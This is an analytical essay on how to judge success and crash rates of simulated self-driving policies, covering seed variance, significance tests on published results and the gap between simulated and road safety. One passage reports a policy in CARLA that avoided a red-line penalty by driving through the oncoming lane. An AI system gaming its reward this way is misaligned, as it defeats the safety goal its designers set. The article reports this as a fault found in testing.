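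There is a shortcut for failures that never occurred in the test, known as the rule of three. If the crash rate is q, the chance of N episodes without a crash is (1 − q)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound of about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A policy with no crashes in 100 episodes could still have a crash rate of 3%, and a tester who wants to claim less than 1% needs about 300 episodes without a crash. With only eight episodes the rule is rough. It gives 38%, while the exact bound is 31%. (This bound allows a 5% error on one side and the interval above allows 2.5% on each, which is why 31% and 63% don't add up to 100%.)

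Like the PAC-Bayes guarantee, all of these formulas assume randomly drawn scenes, so they don't strictly apply to hand-picked routes.

### Why more test scenes can't replace more training runs

Suppose researchers train K policies with K different training seeds and test each of them in M scenes of its own. The true success rates of the policies vary around the method's average, with variance σ². Each measured rate also contains test noise with variance p(1 − p)/M. Averaging over K policies divides both variances by K:

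variance of the average = σ²/K + p(1 − p)/(K × M)

Strictly, p(1 − p) is averaged over the K policies. As M grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving σ²/K. The table assumes an average success rate of 80% and a σ of 10 percentage points, close to Lagrangian SAC's 10.3 points in MetaDrive's safety environment.

| Training seeds | Scenes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error of the average |
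|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |

Testing one policy on a thousand times as many episodes lowers the standard error by only a tenth of a percentage point. Spreading the original 1,000 episodes over 20 policies trained with different seeds cuts the standard error to a quarter of its original value.

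Usually all K policies drive the same M scenes. An unusually hard set of scenes then lowers every policy's success rate, which adds a third variance term that only more scenes can reduce. Testing twenty training seeds on the same eight routes would accurately measure how a method does on those routes, but would give little information about how it does on others.

Whether σ matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether one finished policy is good enough to use can test that policy and ignore the training seeds, because it will never use the policies that other seeds would have produced. A claim about an algorithm, such as "the Lagrangian penalty reduces collisions", needs several seeds for each method, because anyone who runs the code to check it will get a different policy.

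Published values of σ range widely. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), a study of simulated robots that learn to reach goals from stored data, reports average seed variances of 0.0012 to 0.0056, which it calls small. These correspond to standard deviations of 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points, which are large when comparing two methods that differ by five points. Three training runs of the driving planner *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM's 100-point score. Its main tables report a single run, which is reasonable with so little variation. NAVSIM judges only a four-second plan, so small differences between policies may not have time to cause a crash.

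The measured variance between seeds includes test noise, so estimating σ² requires subtracting p(1 − p)/M from it. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which trains simulated robot arms, lists each seed's result over 40 trials. After six rounds of training on placing a cylinder, three seeds reached 85%, 82.5% and 92.5%. Their standard deviation is 5.2 points, and test noise alone would produce about 5.4, so there is no sign that the policies differ. After two rounds with a cube, the results were 95%, 75% and 85%. Their standard deviation is 10 points, compared with 5.6 from test noise, which suggests a σ of about 8 points. But the paper has 24 such groups of three seeds, and one could easily stand out by chance.

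*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) separates uncertainty due to test episodes from uncertainty due to training seeds by testing the same robot-arm policies repeatedly. With the learning method ACT, results from four seeds differed no more than expected by chance. With SmolVLA, the seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started to move. Driving policies would show the same pattern if a policy learned to stay still under one seed but not under another.

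### MetaDrive's safety results with five seeds

MetaDrive's safe-exploration table gives each result with a ± but doesn't define it. Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with five training seeds, and the caption of their generalisation curves describes the shading as the standard deviation. The table's ± values are consistent with that too. CPO's success rate is 21.0% ± 29.0. If 29.0 were the standard error, the standard deviation would be 29.0 × √5, or 65 points, but five rates that average 21% can't have a standard deviation above 46 points. The standard deviation over single episodes would be 41 points, which doesn't match 29.0 either. The ± could arithmetically be a 95% interval, but nothing in the paper suggests that.

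With K seeds and a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for a method's average is:

average ± t × s / √K

For five seeds, t is 2.78, so CPO's interval is 21 ± 36, or −15% to 57%. A success rate can't be negative, so the formula's assumption of a roughly bell-shaped spread doesn't hold here. The five CPO policies must have been very unequal. Success rates of 72%, 12%, 10%, 7% and 4% would produce the published average and standard deviation almost exactly, and so would 55%, 50% and three zeros. Those two numbers therefore don't show whether CPO nearly always fails and got lucky once, as in the first case, or works in two runs out of five, as in the second.

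Welch's t-test compares two methods whose spreads differ:

t = (average₁ − average₂) / √(s₁²/K₁ + s₂²/K₂)

SAC had a success rate of 80.1% ± 4.0 with reward shaping and 71.4% ± 10.3 with a Lagrangian penalty. The difference divided by its standard error is 8.7 / √((4.0² + 10.3²) / 5) = 1.8. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good on average.

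| Comparison | Measure | Difference | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping minus Lagrangian | success rate | 8.7 points | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| SAC, reward shaping minus Lagrangian | cost | 1.48 | 4.4 | 0.003 |
| PPO, Lagrangian minus reward shaping | success rate | 27.0 points | 4.8 | 0.004 |
| PPO, reward shaping minus Lagrangian | cost | 1.51 | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| PPO with reward shaping minus CPO | cost | 1.62 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
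| SAC, Lagrangian minus CPO | cost | 0.19 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The Lagrangian penalty clearly reduced the cost for both algorithms. With PPO it also more than doubled the success rate. With SAC its effect on the success rate is unclear, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 21 percentage points to a gain of 4. Li and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian SAC lowers the cost while giving up little reward. This is a fair conclusion about reward, but five seeds are too few to rule out a large drop in the success rate. If the true difference is 8.7 points, a study would need about 14 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

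CPO's cost of 1.71 is in bold in the published table, although five seeds don't distinguish it from Lagrangian SAC's 1.90. For the two Lagrangian methods, the whole interval lies above the cost limit of 1 (1.35 to 2.45 for SAC, 1.41 to 2.23 for PPO). CPO's interval runs from 0.44 to 2.98, so its average cost may be within the limit or far above it.

Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by K instead of K − 1. If Li and colleagues used such software, every t above is about 12% too high, but the clear results would still be clear after correction.

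### A significance test over 1,000 scenes

Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained every method with four seeds, but their significance tests don't compare seeds. They ran each algorithm with and without SRPL in the same 1,000 validation scenes and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 1,000 pairs of results. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. A success is either 0 or 1, so all non-zero differences have the same size and the test reduces to two counts. If only the SRPL policy arrives in b scenes and only the baseline arrives in c scenes:

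z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With Lagrangian PPO on Waymo, SRPL raised the success rate from 81% to 90%, so b − c is 90. The baseline failed in 190 scenes and the SRPL policy in 100, so b + c is at most 290 and z is at least 5.3. This is very strong evidence that the tested policies differ on scenes of this kind, and someone choosing between them could rely on it.

A significant difference in this test is weak evidence that SRPL improves Lagrangian PPO. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, the standard deviation across training seeds (σ) is 5 points for both, and two policies get different results in about 150 of the 1,000 scenes. The difference between one policy from each method then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, but any difference above 2.4 points is significant under the test. About three quarters of such comparisons would therefore give a significant result. Averaging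 four policies for each method wouldn't help, because it would roughly halve both the standard deviation of the difference and the significance threshold.

The study compares success rates 20 times, across five algorithms, two training datasets and two test datasets. Sixteen of the differences are significant, and SRPL raised the success rate in eight of these and lowered it in the other eight. Keswani and Bhattacharyya read this as evidence that SRPL suits some algorithms and datasets better than others. That may be true, especially for TRPOPID, which improved in all four of its comparisons. But differences between training runs would also produce many significant results in both directions.

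The standard deviations in the tables don't help to decide between these explanations. The 0.33 beside CPO's success rate of 0.88 on Waymo is the standard deviation of single outcomes that are each 0 or 1, and it follows from the success rate alone as √(0.88 × 0.12). The same formula reproduces, to within rounding, 16 of the 20 standard deviations for success when training and test scenes come from the same dataset. If Keswani and Bhattacharyya had first averaged four policies in each scene, the values would normally be smaller. Dividing 0.33 by √1,000 gives a standard error of one percentage point, which describes only the uncertainty from the choice of scenes.

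The off-road rate of CPO with SRPL on nuPlan appears as 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Outcomes of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of 0.40 at a rate of 20%, and it can't exceed about 0.5 at any rate, so this entry must be wrong or measure something else.

The effect sizes have a similar problem. Keswani and Bhattacharyya define r as |z| / √n, where n is the sample size, and report r = 0.85 for the rise from 81% to 90%. With n = 1,000 scenes, r could be at most 0.30, the value it would take if no scene got worse (z = √90). They may have counted only the scenes in which the outcomes differed. In that case r equals (b − c) / (b + c), where b scenes changed from failure to success and c changed from success to failure, and 0.85 corresponds to b ≈ 98 and c ≈ 8. By the convention they cite, 0.85 is a large effect, but it measures how one-sided the changes were rather than the size of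 the 9-point rise in success rate.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also chose not to correct for the number of tests, on the grounds that each comparison addresses a separate question. With costs included, the two results tables contain 40 tests, so about two would be significant by chance if there were no real differences. More than two thirds were significant, so a correction would change little. The choice of scenes instead of seeds as the unit of comparison matters far more.

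### How other recent driving papers handle seeds

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues listed training instability among the limitations of behaviour cloning. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* calculates its intervals over training seeds because Henderson and colleagues (2018) and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) criticised the use of small samples in reinforcement learning generally. Keswani and Bhattacharyya also cite the 2021 critique to support the point that comparing average performance alone is unreliable.

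*Vision–Language Signals* tests whether scores from an image-and-text model make Lagrangian PPO safer. It trained 3, 5 and 10 seeds per method on its Easy, Medium and Hard MetaDrive settings, respectively, and counts an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100. It computes a 95% bootstrap interval by resampling the training seeds with replacement 10,000 times, recalculating the difference between the methods each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. On Hard, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, and the interval for that reduction was 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points.

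A second set of policies, trained with the same effective settings, differed from the first by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard through chance alone. The paper therefore treats the improvement on Hard as detectable but its size as imprecise, which seems right.

Its result on Easy is less certain than the bootstrap interval suggests. The catastrophe rate rose by 18.7 points, with an interval of 5.3 to 35.3. That interval is too narrow because the bootstrap had only three seeds, and so three policies, per method to resample. A t-interval from the same spread would be about 1.7 times as wide and would include zero.

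Marvi and colleagues trained four seeds per method, reported the standard deviation between seeds and applied Welch's test across seeds, so their tests correctly account for variation between training runs. On Waymo, they mark UncArms's score of 99.41% as significantly better than the 99.29% of ordinary self-play, with p below 0.05. Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations gives t = 2.1 and a two-sided p of about 0.08. A one-sided test would give 0.04, which may explain the claim.

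Significance is marked only for the score and the goal rate. The same test gives mixed results on the other three rates. UncArms had fewer cars that did not finish (0.20% compared with 0.24%, p about 0.02), but ordinary self-play had fewer collisions (t = 2.6, p about 0.04) and fewer road departures (t = 3.1, p about 0.03). The evidence for UncArms is stronger on nuPlan, where p is about 0.02 for the score. On Argoverse 2 the difference is larger, but p is about 0.05 because the four policies trained by ordinary self-play vary so much.

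Large driving models are commonly trained with three seeds. *NativeDrive* (2026) lists the NAVSIM score of each seed, and its best additional training task raised the average by 0.41 points, with a gain for every seed. Three gains out of three are weak evidence on their own, because three fair coins all land on the same side a quarter of the time. But if the scores vary as little between seeds as CLOVER's, 0.41 points is a large difference. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which the car's actions affect what happens next. The planner beat its control in all three pairs of runs, by 0.60 points on average, but its score had a standard deviation of 0.65 points between seeds, and the paper describes the margin as within seed variation.

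### Remedies and what they cost

Listing the success, crash, off-road and timeout rates of every seed costs one small table. Readers can then see whether a method like CPO worked in one run or in two, and can run their own tests. Researchers can also save the outcome of every episode together with its scene seed and training seed. That needs only disk space, and it allows a bootstrap over policies and scenes together:

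1. Draw K policies for each method at random, with replacement.
2. Draw M scenes in the same way, and use the same scenes for all policies.
3. Calculate each method's average success rate over the drawn policies and scenes, then the difference between the methods.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

The resulting interval covers both sources of uncertainty, but it is too narrow with three or four seeds. A permutation test is safer with so few. It measures how often randomly dividing the policies into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Three seeds per method allow only 20 divisions, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, compared with 0.03 for four seeds.

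Testing both policies in the same scenes makes a comparison more precise without adding episodes. If two policies succeed in 81% and 90% of 1,000 shared scenes, and their outcomes differ in 106 of them, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if each policy had driven its own 1,000 scenes. Reaching the same precision with separate scenes would take about two and a half times as many episodes. Sharing scenes helps little when the test set is very small. With eight shared routes, an exact test gives a p below 0.05 only if at least six routes change outcome, all in the same direction.

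Pairing does not reduce σ, and it requires scenes that repeat exactly. *Vision–Language Signals* reports that MetaDrive can generate new traffic at every reset even if the scene seed is the same, so the study fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each episode.

Choosing one main measure before the experiment prevents researchers from picking whichever rate came out best. This matters for driving because the rates often move in opposite directions, as they do for UncArms on Waymo. The drawback is that a surprising result in another rate can only justify a new experiment.

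If several rates matter equally, the tests need a correction. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. Holm's method keeps it at 5% by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05. It stops at the first p-value that fails. None of the differences in UncArms's score, collision rate and off-road rate on Waymo passes this test. In MetaDrive's safety results, Holm's limits for the four smallest of the six p-values run from 0.008 to 0.017. The three smallest pass, but the fourth, for CPO's lower cost compared with reward-shaped PPO, does not. Stricter limits also make real effects harder to detect. With four seeds per method and three tests, Holm's first step raises the t-value required for significance from about 2.4 to 3.3.

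Only more training seeds reduce σ²/K, and the time they take varies a lot. One of Marvi and colleagues' training runs takes about nine hours on a single older graphics processor, so going from four seeds to ten for two methods would add about 108 hours. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report 12 to 20 hours per run on a much faster processor. Ten methods on two datasets with four seeds each make 80 runs, and going to ten seeds would add 120 runs, or 1,440 to 2,400 hours. The original 80 runs would also have been enough to train one algorithm with and without SRPL on both datasets, using 20 seeds for each combination.

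## What simulated failure rates say about safety on real roads

More scenes and training seeds make a simulated crash rate more precise, but it still measures only driving in a simulator. The lowest published rates are now close to zero, and whether they are evidence of safe driving on real roads depends on what caused the remaining failures, how far the cars drove and how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

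### Near-perfect results from self-play

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained one small network to drive all the cars in recorded Waymo scenes. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and each car's goal is the recorded driver's final position. A car earns 1 point for coming within 2 metres of its goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or touching the road edge. The network receives information about the car's surroundings up to 50 metres away and has no memory of earlier time steps. Training took 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

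Even after a collision or a road departure, a car kept driving until it reached its goal, where the simulator removed it, or until the nine-second episode ended. A car could therefore hit another and still count as having reached its goal.

In 10,000 held-out scenes, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The best imitation models at the time collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%.

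These figures somewhat overstate how well the cars drive, because many of them start right next to their goals. Among cars that had to drive more than 2 metres, 99.40% arrived, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. These rates are also per car, and a scene can contain dozens of cars. In about 9% of the scenes, at least one car collided, left the road or failed to arrive. Anyone using these cars as background traffic to test another policy needs this per-scene figure rather than the per-car rate.

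Later work has reached even lower rates, but only in some kinds of traffic. The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained in 2026 with 30 hours of human data had a collision rate of 0.0% when it drove all the vehicles in held-out scenes and 1.4% when it drove among replayed human drivers. Other policies, which they trained in recorded traffic, had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% in that kind of traffic but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. A policy seems to do best in the kind of traffic it trained in, and none of these tests included human drivers who react to it.

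### Policy errors and simulator artefacts

When a failure rate is low, the remaining failures can be mostly the policy's fault or mostly the simulator's. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures of their self-play policies in Waymax and sorted them by cause. They don't assign blame, so the last column below is a judgement based on their descriptions. The counts are calculated from their percentages.

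| Cause | Share | Failures | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives too close to the road edge and hits it | 18% | 10 | policy |
| Turns away from the edge too sharply and clips it with the rear | 14% | 8 | policy |
| Leaves too little room when passing a vehicle | 13% | 7 | policy |
| Moves into another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hits it | 11% | 6 | policy |
| Hits a vehicle that brakes in front of it or while coming from the side | 14% | 8 | mostly policy |
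| A vehicle appears in front of or inside the ego vehicle | 20% | 11 | simulator |
| Other | 10% | 6 | unclear |

At least 31 of the 56 failures (55%) are policy errors. A policy that hits a braking vehicle was usually following too closely, but the simulated car may also have braked for no good reason, so some of the eight collisions of this kind may not be the policy's fault.

No driver can avoid hitting a car that suddenly appears in the space their own car occupies. A crash with a car that appears just in front may be avoidable. The scenes are recorded by a real vehicle's sensors, so a car hidden behind a truck appears only when the sensors first detect it. Real drivers also encounter hidden cars, and careful ones slow down where they can't see.

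The 20% share for such appearances is uncertain. If the 56 failures were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from 11% to 32%.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did the same kind of analysis for Gigaflow and got almost the opposite result. Their policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. They attribute 55.6% of these to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic, such as swerving into the ego vehicle. Another 41.7% began with the ego vehicle already in contact with something, typically a pedestrian. The remaining five collisions (2.7%) were avoidable and the policy's fault.

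The two analyses are compatible. Sisask and colleagues' better policy collided in 2.20% of its Waymax scenes, about five times as often as Gigaflow. As a policy improves, it causes fewer collisions itself, so simulator artefacts account for a larger share of those that remain. Gigaflow's unavoidable collisions alone occur in about 0.41% of scenes. Below roughly that level, a lower collision rate in Waymax may mean only that a policy handles the simulator's faults better.

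Gigaflow's developers judged their own policy, which matters, but they published videos of all the reported failures, so others can check the five. On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the developers judged none of them avoidable. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two from other vehicles running red lights. A cautious human driver might have avoided some of the last six, for example by slowing down before a junction.

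### From crashes per scene to crashes per kilometre

Real crash rates are per distance. A simulated rate converts as follows:

distance per crash = average distance per episode / crash rate

The Waymo routes that Keswani and Bhattacharyya selected average 130 metres, so a crash rate of 0.4% means one crash every 32.5 kilometres. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe Waymax and nuPlan scenes as shorter than 100 metres. At that length, the same rate would mean less than 25 kilometres between crashes. The table assumes 130 metres for every simulated result.

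| Drivers and events counted | Rate per scene | Distance per event |
|---|---|---|
| Sisask and colleagues' better policy in Waymax, all collisions | 2.20% | 5.9 km |
| Recorded human drives in Waymax, all collisions | 0.61% | 21 km |
| Cornelisse and colleagues' 2025 cars that had to drive, all collisions | 0.5% | 26 km |
| Gigaflow in Waymax, all collisions | 0.42% | 31 km |
| Gigaflow in Waymax, avoidable and at fault | 0.011% | 1,150 km |
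| Human drivers in San Francisco, crashes | – | 24,800 km |
| Human drivers in the United States, police-reported crashes | – | 829,000 km |

The last two figures come from a University of Michigan study of ride-hail drivers and from national statistics for 2021, both of which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. Cornelisse and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025, estimating that their cars crash about once every 30 minutes (nine seconds divided by 0.5%), which they called well below human ability.

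The conversion is unreliable, as the row for recorded human drives shows. It gives those drivers one crash every 21 kilometres, about 39,000 times the national rate, though they presumably had no accident. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that Gigaflow drives thousands of times worse than people do.

Robotaxis provide a better comparison because they drive on real roads. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two studies by Kusano and colleagues of Waymo's cars without a human driver. In the first, which covers 7.1 million miles, the cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, so they drove about 2.2 times as far per police-reported crash. Even if human drivers had such crashes five times as often in Waymo's cities as nationally, Waymo's cars would have one every 365,000 kilometres. The second study covers 56.7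 million miles and splits the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo's cars also led to 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared only with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. All these figures describe a complete system with its own sensors, maps and choice of streets, so they are not evidence about the safety of policies trained in a research simulator.

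### Why the comparison is loose

A police-reported crash is usually more serious than a simulated collision, which can be just a touch between two rectangles. The two human figures in the table differ by a factor of 33, probably in large part because ride-hail recordings include minor bumps that nobody reports to the police. City traffic presumably explains some of the rest. The national figure also counts a two-car crash once, although it involves two drivers, so an individual driver crashes up to about twice as often as the table shows.

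Minor contacts don't explain everything, though. About 95% of the at-fault collisions in the 2026 tests by Cornelisse and colleagues were above Waymo's 1 mph reporting threshold, so Waymo would count them, though they might not appear in police statistics.

Comparing unlike events can also make autonomous vehicles look good. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides their reported incidents by miles driven and gets 1.67 per million miles, close to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the incidents include near misses and software faults, and they come from several places, while the mileage covers only California. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from the similarity.

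What the scenes contain also skews simulated failure rates. Short recordings with merges, unprotected turns and pedestrians contain more conflicts per kilometre than an ordinary commute, which makes the rates too high. Leaving out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, as Cornelisse and colleagues did in 2025, makes them too low.

Unusual situations barely affect a policy's average score over ordinary scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues tested one such situation by moving the goals of 27 cars in 13 scenes to places behind the cars. The cars had handled the original scenes perfectly, but with the new goals only 53.5% arrived and 10% collided. Fewer than 2% of the cars in the dataset have to reverse or make a U-turn, so a policy can fail at these maneuvers and still score above 98%. After 15 minutes of further training on the 13 scenes, all the cars arrived, but that doesn't show how they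 would do in other scenes.

Simulated traffic can also make collision rates too high or too low. Replayed vehicles cause extra collisions because they don't brake for the ego vehicle, while copies of the policy may give way too readily. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The side road had a stop line, and the policy drove both cars. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When they hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

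The two copies of the policy avoid each other because they have the same habits. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, so a policy with a simulated crash rate of zero could still cause crashes at real junctions.

Gigaflow's figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents has the same weakness. At face value, it is 3.6 times the national figure for human drivers. For that test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements, let the policy act more often and set every road user to put safety first. The cars averaged about 20 km/h. The test was meant to show that simulated traffic could be very stable, and it did, but in most cities some drivers are careless and drivers don't all behave alike.

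Most of these policies also receive the exact positions of nearby vehicles, while a real car has to infer them from cameras and other sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, worked on this problem in three steps:

1. A teacher policy learned by self-play from exact positions.
2. A student policy learned to imitate the teacher from simple computer-drawn views, in which vehicles are plain boxes.
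3. Rowe and colleagues then retrained only the part of the student that interprets images, using real camera images.

In the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM, the student completed 50.1% of its routes on average, ranging from 78.6% on easy scenes to about 33% on hard ones. A policy with the same type of network, trained on human driving, averaged 49.8%. Self-play therefore worked about as well as human data, but both completion rates were far below those reported for policies given exact positions. The use of cameras explains only part of this gap, because HUGSIM's scenes are also different and often harder.

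### How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

Even with a perfectly realistic simulator, the usual test sets would be too small to show that a policy crashes as rarely as people do. At 130 metres each, 10,000 scenes amount to 1,300 kilometres. By the rule of three, a policy that drove them all without a crash could still crash about once every 430 kilometres. To support a claim of one crash per 829,000 kilometres, it would need to complete about 19 million scenes without a crash. The version of the Waymo dataset that Cornelisse and colleagues used in 2025 has 160,147 scenes.

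The argument about road tests goes back to Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. In *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016, they asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If a fleet with that rate drives m miles, the probability of no deaths is:

e^(−1.09 × m / 100,000,000)

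A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A self-driving fleet would therefore need to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers before they go on sale.

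The number of miles needed depends on how common the event is. At 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, a crash-free fleet would need only 1.4 million miles to show that it does no worse. This is why Kusano and colleagues could find clear differences in crashes after 7.1 million miles, which was too few to show much about deaths.

Waymo's fleet has since reached the scale Kalra and Paddock considered. The paper on liability pricing cites 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. At the 2016 human rate, about 2.2 deaths would be expected in 200 million miles, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have an 11% chance of no deaths. So even a record without deaths would not show with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. A company can also gather this evidence only by first putting thousands of passengers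 in its cars, and after a major software update it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

Simulation removes the shortage of miles. Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million kilometres per hour in training, for less than $5 per million kilometres, so it could drive 275 million miles in about 61 hours for roughly $2,200. But the extra miles reduce only the statistical error. If crashes are ten times rarer in the simulated traffic than they would be on the road, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, however many miles are simulated.

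More recently, researchers have tried to get more information from each simulated mile. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations, then corrected for how rarely these occur in normal driving. They report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The correction needs a good model of how often people drive dangerously, so this method also depends on realism.

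### What the rates are good for before a road test

The main argument for using simulated rates is that they help developers find faults. From the clipped road edges in Waymax, for example, developers can see that they could work on how the policy turns when its rear is close to the edge. Sisask and colleagues also found that in 16% of the red-light violations they examined in CARLA, the policy was avoiding a training penalty. It lost points in training for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only its own lane, so the policy drove around the line through the oncoming lane. They learned, without anyone getting hurt, that the penalty needs to cover the junction as well.

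Simulation can also show engineers which drives to review first. Marvi and colleagues ranked about 113,000 drives by how uncertain the policy was. In the most uncertain tenth, 14.96% collided, left the road or didn't finish, compared with 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth. If the overall failure rate is about 3.6%, the sum of their published rates, the most uncertain tenth contains around two fifths of the failures. Engineers who start with those drives will find faults much faster than by picking drives at random.

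Comparisons between policies are more reliable than the rates themselves, because artefacts affect every policy that drives the same scenes. However, the ranking of policies can change with the traffic around them. In the 2026 tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation model SMART collided about six times as often as the policy trained by self-play alone when each drove among copies of itself (6.1% and 1.0%). Among replayed human drivers, SMART had fewer at-fault collisions than the self-play policy. A developer choosing one policy for a road test should give more weight to a ranking that holds in several kinds of traffic.

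A high failure rate in simulation is stronger evidence about road safety than a low one. Driving in a simulator that gives the policy exact positions and simple physics is easier than driving on a public road. A policy that keeps hitting things in such a simulator is therefore unfit for public roads, unless the failures are artefacts, while one that hits nothing may still crash on a real road.

That asymmetry is the main argument against treating low simulated failure rates as evidence of road safety. Developers mostly agree. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question whether their 2026 results transfer to real roads, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that methods for moving policies from simulation to reality have to come before any claims about the physical world. Sisask and colleagues want to deploy a policy in the Estonian city of Tartu but consider their failure rates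 still too high.

The rates don't include some dangerous behaviour, because not stopping for a pedestrian counts as a failure only if the car hits them. The policy that Sisask and colleagues tested stopped in 39% of 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15% of scenes.

To become evidence about roads, the rates would first need to be weighted by exposure, meaning how often each situation occurs in real driving:

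crashes per kilometre = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + f_Kc_K

Here f is the number of times per kilometre that a situation occurs on real roads, and c is the probability that the policy crashes in it. Simulation can estimate c, but f has to come from road data. For example, a policy that hits 2% of obstacles crashes in 42% of simulated episodes with 27 obstacles each. If a real driver met such an obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres, the same policy would hit one only once every 50,000 kilometres. To support a claim about injuries, we would also have to multiply each term by the probability that a crash in that situation hurts someone.

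The values of c then need to be checked for realism. The most direct check would be to run a driving system with a known road record in the simulator and compare its simulated crashes with its real ones. The comparison should cover each crash type as well as the total, because too many simulated rear-end collisions could offset too few intersection collisions. The eleven crash types in Kusano and colleagues' study could be used for this. Few research groups have access to a system that has driven millions of miles, so for now mostly robotaxi companies can do this check.
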